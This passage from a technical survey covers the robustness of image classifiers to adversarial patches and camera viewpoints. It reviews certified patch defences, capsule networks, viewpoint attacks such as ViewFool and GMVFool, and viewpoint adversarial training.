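PatchCleanser's certificate applies to clean test images with known labels. A user can learn from it how often the defence will work, but not whether to trust the answer for a particular image. Replacing the true label with the classifier's own answer doesn't solve this. If a patch has fooled the classifier, the mask that covers the patch changes the answer back, so the predictions disagree and the image fails the check.

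Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a way around this in *MRCert*. A patched image and its clean original differ only inside the patch, so a single patch can turn either into the other. If the defence can prove that no single patch would change its answer for the image it receives, the clean original must get the same answer. But that image may already contain a patch, so the proof has to cover images with two patches.

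MRCert therefore applies up to four masks at once. If no pair of masks changes the classifier's answer, it treats the image as clean or harmlessly patched. Otherwise, it looks for a first mask after which no two further masks change the answer, which suggests that the first mask has covered the patch. It certifies that answer only if adding any three masks to the first leaves the answer unchanged.

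Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide. Among the images whose patch fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned and certified the right class for 35.1%. *PatchCURE* (2023), a successor to PatchCleanser that can mask a network's feature maps as well as the image, certified none. With 32-pixel patches, the figures were 24.8% and zero. PatchCURE gave the right class more often over all the attacked images (67.6% against 62.4% with the smaller patch), but MRCert can identify some of the answers that are safe to trust.

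The stricter test also certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE does, 57.8% against 63.5% for the smaller patch and 39.5% against 53.4% for the larger one. Ordinary accuracy is almost the same (81.3% and 81.6% for the smaller patch). Checking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training against patches gives no guarantee. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the two are hard to rank even when the patch is the same size. For 8×8-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, Rao and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 54.9% accuracy under their attack, which avoided the centre of the image. PatchGuard, built on derandomised smoothing, certified 41.8%, and the adversarially trained network's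 worst-case accuracy could be above or below that. PatchCleanser's higher figure on CIFAR-10, 89.1%, is for a smaller patch (2.4% of the image instead of 6%) and a transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

Neither PatchCleanser nor Rao and colleagues' adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy much. Adversarial training requires extra computation during training, after which the network classifies an image in a single pass. PatchCleanser adds little to training but makes at least 36 predictions for every image it classifies.

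Both approaches require a guess about the attacker. An adversarially trained network may still resist a patch somewhat larger than those in training, but PatchCleanser's proof no longer holds if the patch is even one pixel wider than assumed, because there may then be no single mask that covers it. The proof still holds if the patch is smaller than assumed, and certified accuracy falls only gradually as the assumed size grows. With 36 masks and the transformer, it drops from 62.1% for a 32-pixel patch to 46.1% for a 64-pixel one and 20.5% for a 112-pixel one, which covers a quarter of the image.

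The guarantee also depends on the patch's shape. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of 500 ImageNet images against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area. None of these proofs applies to small pixel changes spread over the whole image, because every mask leaves some of the altered pixels visible.

Certifying an image against two patches is harder than certifying it against one larger patch. The first round must try every pair of masks to cover both patches, and the certificate requires correct answers under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, that means 66,711 occlusions instead of 666. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of the 500 images against two patches that each cover 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. The gap widens as the patches grow. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE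 can't certify any image against two patches 48 pixels wide, while PatchCleanser still certifies 46.1% against one 64-pixel patch, whose area is only slightly smaller than that of the two combined.

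## Adversarial viewpoints of three-dimensional objects

An attacker who can choose the camera's position can fool a classifier without altering the image. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, searched for misleading views of everyday objects. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 86% of ordinary photographs of the same classes, but only 9% of these views. Pooling over positions gives little protection because rotating an object in depth does more than shift its parts within the image.

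### What a turn does to the parts

A mug 200 pixels wide, seen from far away, has a round logo 20 pixels across facing the camera. If the mug turns by an angle $\phi$ around its vertical axis, the logo moves sideways by $100\sin\phi$ pixels and narrows to $20\cos\phi$ pixels.

| Turn | Sideways movement (pixels) | Width of the logo (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 20 |
| 30° | 50 | 17 |
| 60° | 87 | 10 |
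| Between 90° and 270° | hidden | hidden |

Global pooling over a logo detector can tolerate the movement of 87 pixels. But a detector for round logos may not respond to one squashed to half its width, and no detector responds to a logo on the far side. The handle may also come into view. The proof that global average pooling gives invariance assumes that the feature map only shifts, but here its contents change.

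A designer can add detectors for other views and keep the best match, as CompNets do with their four templates per class. This helps only with views that the training images cover.

### Capsules that vote on a pose

Capsule networks replace pooling with a test of whether an object's parts agree about its pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the viewer. A capsule is a group of numbers that describes one part or one object. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) gave each capsule a probability that the part or object is present and a 4×4 matrix for its pose. Part $i$ predicts the pose of object $j$ by multiplying its own pose $M_i$ by a learned matrix $W_{ij}$, which stands for the fixed relation between the part and the whole:

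$$V_{ij}=M_iW_{ij}.$$

If a change of viewpoint multiplies every part's pose by the same matrix $T$, each vote becomes $TM_iW_{ij}=TV_{ij}$, so votes that agreed before still agree.

In an invented example where the pose is a single angle, a bicycle's wheel, saddle and handlebar produce votes of 30°, 31° and 29° for the bicycle's direction. After the camera moves by 20°, the votes become 50°, 51° and 49°, which still agree. A heap of bicycle parts can fool pooled part detectors, but its votes might be 10°, 75° and 140°, and the network would reject the bicycle because they disagree.

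The network finds groups of agreeing votes by a procedure called routing:

1. Divide each part's vote equally among all the candidate objects.
2. For each object, compute the mean and spread of the votes assigned to it, and activate the object if the votes lie close together.
3. Reassign each vote towards the active objects whose mean it fits best.
4. Repeat, usually for three rounds in all.

The algebra assumes that the early layers estimate each part's pose correctly from the pixels. They learn to do this from training images, so an unfamiliar view can still cause errors, and a hidden part can't provide a useful vote.

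### Tests on unseen viewpoints

Hinton and colleagues tested the capsule network on smallNORB, a set of greyscale images of toy animals, people, aeroplanes, cars and trucks. Each toy appears from 18 directions around it and 9 heights. The comparison network had two convolutional layers, each with 2×2 max pooling, and a dense layer of 1,024 units. When trained on all viewpoints, the capsule network had an error rate of 1.8% on new toys, compared with 5.2% for the comparison network. It also had fewer parameters, 310,000 compared with 4.2 million.

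For the harder test, the researchers trained both networks on 6 of the 18 viewing directions and tested them on the other 12. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training the capsule network once it matched the convolutional network's 3.7% error rate on familiar directions. On the new directions, the error rates were 13.5% for the capsule network and 20% for the convolutional network. In a similar test with new camera heights, they were 12.3% and 17.8%.

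Capsules made about 30% fewer errors on unseen views. Their error rate still more than tripled when the viewing direction was new, so the network was far from invariant. The tests also used fixed sets of views, and nobody searched for the worst one.

The capsule network also looked robust to small pixel changes. Under a single-step gradient attack, its accuracy never fell below 20%, the level of guessing among five classes, while the convolutional network's fell well below that. It also did much better under an attack with several smaller steps. But when Hinton and colleagues tested both networks on adversarial images made using another convolutional network, the capsule network had no noticeable advantage. This suggests that its gradients were a poor guide for the attacker. They checked for this and found fewer zero gradients than in the convolutional network, though the gradients were about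 a hundred times smaller.

### Three replies

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how large a pixel change four attacks needed to fool capsule and convolutional networks. They used an earlier kind of capsule, from *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), which represents a pose by a list of numbers instead of a matrix. On MNIST, all four attacks needed larger changes to fool the capsule network than a convolutional network of equal accuracy. On CIFAR-10, three of the four needed smaller changes for the capsule network. For example, a black-box attack needed an average change of length 0.72 for the capsule network and 1.38 for the convolutional network. They conclude that capsule networks are as easy to fool as convolutional ones, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST.

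*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) reports a more telling experiment. Gu, Wu and Tresp suspected that routing hides the useful gradients, so their attack skips the routing, averages the parts' votes, and follows the gradient of that average. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to roughly the usual 8/255, ordinary PGD cut the capsule network's accuracy to 17.3% and the vote attack cut it to 4.8%. A ResNet-18 with about the same accuracy on unaltered images fell to 0%.

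Adversarial training removed the remaining difference. The ResNet kept 43.9% accuracy under PGD and the capsule network kept 43.7% under the vote attack. The ResNet was also four points more accurate on untouched images. Gu, Wu and Tresp tested the older capsules, so their result casts doubt on the 2018 figures but does not refute them.

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* reported that, after training on digits that were only shifted, a capsule network reached 79% accuracy on affNIST, a set of rotated, stretched, slanted and shifted digits, while a convolutional network reached 66%. In the third reply, *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) pointed out that this convolutional network had no global average pooling. They built a plain network with two convolutional layers, global average pooling and an output layer. It reached 94.1% on affNIST,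 with the same accuracy on ordinary digits as the capsule network and fewer than half as many parameters.

The plain network also differs from the old baseline in depth and filter size, so pooling may not explain the whole gain. Comparing capsule networks with each other gives cleaner evidence. A capsule network that uses the same matrices $W$ at every position and averages the votes, which is in effect global average pooling, scored 93.6%, while one with separate matrices for each position scored 80.5%. Replacing the average with routing in the first network lowered its score to 90.1%. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites a finding that every routing method proposed up to then did worse than uniform or random routing.

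In one of their tests, where two digits overlapped, a network with global average pooling did much worse than capsules, because pooling merges the evidence from both digits. A convolutional network with dense layers and large filters did best, at 97.1% against 95.2% for capsules.

None of the three replies repeats the smallNORB experiment, and distorting a flat digit is much simpler than rotating a toy. The baseline in Hinton and colleagues' 2018 comparison also lacked global average pooling, so that comparison may have the same weakness. Until someone repeats it with a better baseline, the advantage of capsules on unseen viewpoints is neither refuted nor well established.

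### Searching over camera positions

A viewpoint attack needs pictures of the object from any position the attacker wants to try. *ViewFool* (Dong et al., 2022) gets these pictures from a neural radiance field, a small network trained on photographs of one object from many sides. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour and a density. A program renders each pixel by adding up the colours along the line of sight through it, giving less weight to points behind dense material.

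Six numbers describe the camera: three angles and three displacements. A grid search like Engstrom and colleagues' would be too slow here, because ten values for each of six numbers would require a million renderings per object. ViewFool instead learns a probability distribution $p$ over camera positions $v$ by maximising

$$\mathbb E_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),\,y)\big]+\lambda H(p),$$

where $R(v)$ is the rendered image, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the true class and $L$ the loss. The entropy $H(p)$ is larger when the distribution is more spread out, so the second term keeps the search from collapsing onto a single view. A spread of bad views is also more likely to fool the classifier on the real object, since the radiance field is only an approximation of it.

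Following gradients through the renderer would take too much memory, so the program samples camera positions from the current distribution, renders the object from each one, records the loss, and moves the distribution towards the positions with high loss. The attack therefore treats the classifier as a black box.

ViewFool uses a single bell-shaped distribution, so it can find only one region of views that fool the classifier, even though a chair, for example, might be hard to recognize both from below and from directly behind. Ruan and colleagues' attack, GMVFool, uses a mixture of $K$ such distributions, each with its own centre, width and weight. The table shows how often the resulting views fooled four classifiers with ordinary training.

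| Attack success rate (%) | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DeiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 64.1 | 79.2 | 32.3 | 19.9 |
| ViewFool | 91.5 | 95.6 | 80.4 | 73.9 |
| GMVFool, one component | 92.1 | 95.8 | 80.6 | 74.0 |
| GMVFool, five components | 91.6 | 95.6 | 78.9 | 70.2 |

The two transformers, DeiT and Swin, look fairly robust when the views are random. Searching for adversarial views raises the success rate against Swin from 20% to 74%, so testing on random views badly underestimates its weakness. GMVFool with five components fools the classifiers about as often as ViewFool, with far more varied views. It also takes about 3 minutes per object, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool, probably in large part because it uses a faster type of radiance field.

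### Training on the views that fool

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) puts this search inside the usual min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{p_i}\Big(\mathbb E_{v\sim p_i}\big[L(f_\theta(R_i(v)),\,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big).$$

The attacker now chooses a distribution $p_i$ of bad views for each training object $i$. Ruan and colleagues made their own dataset, IM3D, which has 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on 90% of the objects and kept the rest for testing.

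Solving the inner problem from scratch for every object in every round would take too long, so VIAT runs the full search once at the start and afterwards refines the distributions of only some objects in each class. In late rounds, the distributions also tended to shrink to a few views, and the network overfitted to those. To counter this, VIAT draws an object's view from the distribution of another object in the same class half of the time. This can work because a view that makes one sofa hard to recognize usually does the same for other sofas. VIAT also mixes the rendered images with ordinary photographs in a ratio of 1 to 32.

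| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50: photographs | ViewFool | GMVFool | ViT-B/16: photographs | ViewFool | GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| Common views added | 85.8 | 16.5 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| Random views added | 85.8 | 34.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.0 | 67.3 |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.7 | 55.1 | 58.8 | 92.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.7 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 82.8 | 83.1 |

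VIAT raised accuracy under GMVFool by 51 points for the ResNet and 54 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Adversarial training against pixel changes reduces accuracy on photographs, but VIAT caused almost none of this loss. Training on random views alone produced about half of the gain under GMVFool for the ResNet and 70% for the transformer, so the search for adversarial views matters more for the ResNet. The networks had not seen the test objects before, but there were only about 100, all synthetic.

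### ImageNet-V+ and real photographs

Ruan and colleagues also used GMVFool to build ImageNet-V+, a fixed test set of nearly 100,000 misleading views. The best of 40 existing classifiers, a very large transformer trained as a masked autoencoder, classified 29.4% of the views correctly. Models adversarially trained on pixel changes also did poorly.

The next table gives results before and after VIAT. Its last two columns show certified accuracy for small camera movements.

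| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-V+: ordinary | VIAT | Certified: ordinary | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 41 | 77 |
| Inception-v3 | 11.3 | 35.7 | 29 | 61 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 12.6 | 26.9 | 32 | 61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 14.3 | 33.8 | 24 | 66 |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.9 | 34.5 | 31 | 67 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.8 | 75.5 | 78 | 94 |
| DeiT-B | 17.5 | 61.1 | 78 | 91 |
| Swin-B | 24.0 | 79.3 | 85 | 90 |

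The scores of 61% to 79% for the transformers trained with VIAT probably overstate their robustness to changes in viewpoint. ImageNet-V+ shows the 1,000 objects in IM3D, and VIAT trained on nine tenths of them, so the test partly measures how well a network remembers particular objects. The low score of the ordinary ViT-B/16 understates its robustness, because GMVFool chose the views to fool that model.

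VIAT improved accuracy much less on other test sets. On ImageNet-V, an older and smaller set of adversarial views that came with ViewFool, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 28.2% to 39.0%, while adding random views instead raised it to 32.8%. Accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D, a set of video frames of real objects, and from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs from unusual angles. In videos of five kinds of everyday object, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. These real images don't show the worst view of each object, which leaves less room for improvement, but the results also suggest that much of the 51-point gain is specific to rendered objects under attack.

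### What the certificate covers

The certified figures come from ViewRS, which adds random noise to the camera's position, much as TSS adds it to the pixels. It renders the object from 1,000 positions scattered randomly around a starting view and averages the classifier's answers. If the right class has a probability of at least $p$ in this average, the answer cannot change for any camera movement shorter than

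$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the random positions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the $\sigma$ of 0.1 used in the tests, a $p$ of 0.93 gives a radius of about 0.15. Sampling leaves a 0.1% chance of error.

A certified radius of 0.1 corresponds to a turn of at most 3°, 7° or 18°, depending on the axis. VIAT raised the average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 for ResNet-50 and from 0.167 to 0.201 for ViT-B/16. The certificate therefore covers only a small region around the usual view of an object, whereas GMVFool can move the camera all the way around it. The certificate also applies to the radiance field rather than the object itself. The smoothed classifier can't run on a single photograph because it needs renderings from nearby positions.

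### Architecture, training and pooling

Both architecture and training affect these results. Under direct attack, switching from ordinary training to VIAT raised accuracy by more than 50 points, and switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 raised it by 20 to 24. The transformer was also 7 points more accurate on photographs, so part of its lead may reflect a better classifier overall. On ImageNet-V+, the five convolutional networks gained 14 to 24 points from VIAT and the three transformers gained 44 to 64. The transformers evidently learned more from the same misleading views, but some of that advantage may come from memorizing objects, since objects were repeated between training and test.

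None of these studies isolates the effect of pooling under a viewpoint attack. A ResNet-50 pools its final feature map globally, but it also differs from a transformer in almost every other respect. The closest evidence is Gu, Tresp and Hu's comparison on distorted digits, where global average pooling helped considerably. A direct test would train two copies of a ResNet-50, one with global average pooling and one with dense layers in its place, and use GMVFool to search for viewpoints that fool each one. This would be easy to run because the attack needs only the classifiers' outputs.

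### Objects made to fool from many viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues reversed the problem in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. ViewFool keeps the object fixed and looks for bad camera positions. Their method keeps a range of camera positions fixed and changes the object's surface pattern $z$ so that the classifier reports a chosen wrong class $t$ from as many of them as possible:

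$$\max_z\;\mathbb E_{v}\big[\log P(t\mid R(v,z))\big],$$

with a limit or penalty on how much the pattern may differ from the original. In each step, the program renders the object from several random viewpoints, often with random lighting and noise, and follows the average gradient. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles.

Looking again from another side is not an effective defence against such an object. VIAT trains only on objects with their normal surfaces, so its results give no reason to expect that it protects against this attack.

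### Vision-language models

Ruan and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models on photographs, on ordinary renderings of the IM3D objects, and on ImageNet-V+.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | IM3D | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 53.4 | 2.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 76.9 | 66.6 | 38.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 48.5 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L/14 | 73.9 | 76.4 | 50.1 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-G/14 | 77.4 | 83.8 | 57.9 |

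The first two rows compare two versions of CLIP, which helps separate the effect of architecture from that of training. The transformer is 12 to 13 points ahead on photographs and ordinary renderings but 35 points ahead on adversarial views, even though GMVFool chose those views to fool a ViT-B/16. This is some of the best evidence that architecture matters. Larger models also did better, but even the best lost about 26 points between ordinary and adversarial renderings.

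Ruan, Dong and colleagues applied the training approach to models like CLIP in *Omniview-Tuning* (2024). They collected more than four million image-caption pairs showing objects from many sides, and fine-tuned the models on these pairs while trying to preserve the models' original abilities. The earlier VIAT experiments used only about 900 training objects, so the new dataset addresses the shortage of data as well as of unusual views.

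### Views with too little information

Some views are hard for any classifier. A framed painting seen exactly from the side is a thin line, so no classifier can identify it, however much it is trained. Vision researchers call these accidental viewpoints. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for them in nine foundation models, large general-purpose networks whose features serve many tasks.

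They measured how unstable a view is by comparing its features with those of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{ins}(v)=\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}d\big(f(v),f(u)\big).$$

$N(v)$ is the set of nearby camera positions and $d$ is the cosine distance between feature lists. They counted the top 3% of views as unstable and split these into two clusters, one mostly of accidental views and the other mostly of unusual ones, such as a mattress seen from an angle that makes it look like a closed laptop. Then they trained a single linear layer on each model's features to name the object. These are the results for five of the nine models on ABO, a set of rendered household products, and CO3D:

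| Accuracy (%) | ABO: stable | Unusual | Accidental | CO3D: stable | Unusual | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 77.5 |
| DINOv2 | 95.3 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 98.9 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Masked autoencoder | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.9 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 66.5 |
| SigLIP | 96.0 | 81.8 | 73.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 81.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1 | 88.4 | 79.3 | 99.7 | 96.5 | 87.3 |

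ConvNeXt, the only convolutional network in the table, is the most accurate on accidental views in both data sets. This counts against the idea that transformers always handle viewpoint better. It doesn't show that convolution is better, because ConvNeXt is also nearly ten times the size of the DINOv2 model.

The sets of accidental views overlapped much more between models than the sets of unusual views did (0.52 versus 0.12, where 1 means identical sets). This makes sense if accidental views depend mainly on the object's shape, while unusual ones depend on each model's training data. More varied training images could therefore fix many of the errors on unusual views, but neither pooling nor adversarial training can remove the limit that an accidental view sets on worst-case accuracy.

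All the vision-language and foundation models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 2026, but they used rotation within the picture, which doesn't change which surfaces of an object are visible.

A system that can't recognize an object from an accidental view may still be able to detect that the view is accidental. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a single image's features whether the view was unstable. It was right for 82% to 97% of the ABO views, depending on the model, and for 72% to 77% of the CO3D views. A robot could use this prediction to decide when to move its camera before identifying an object.
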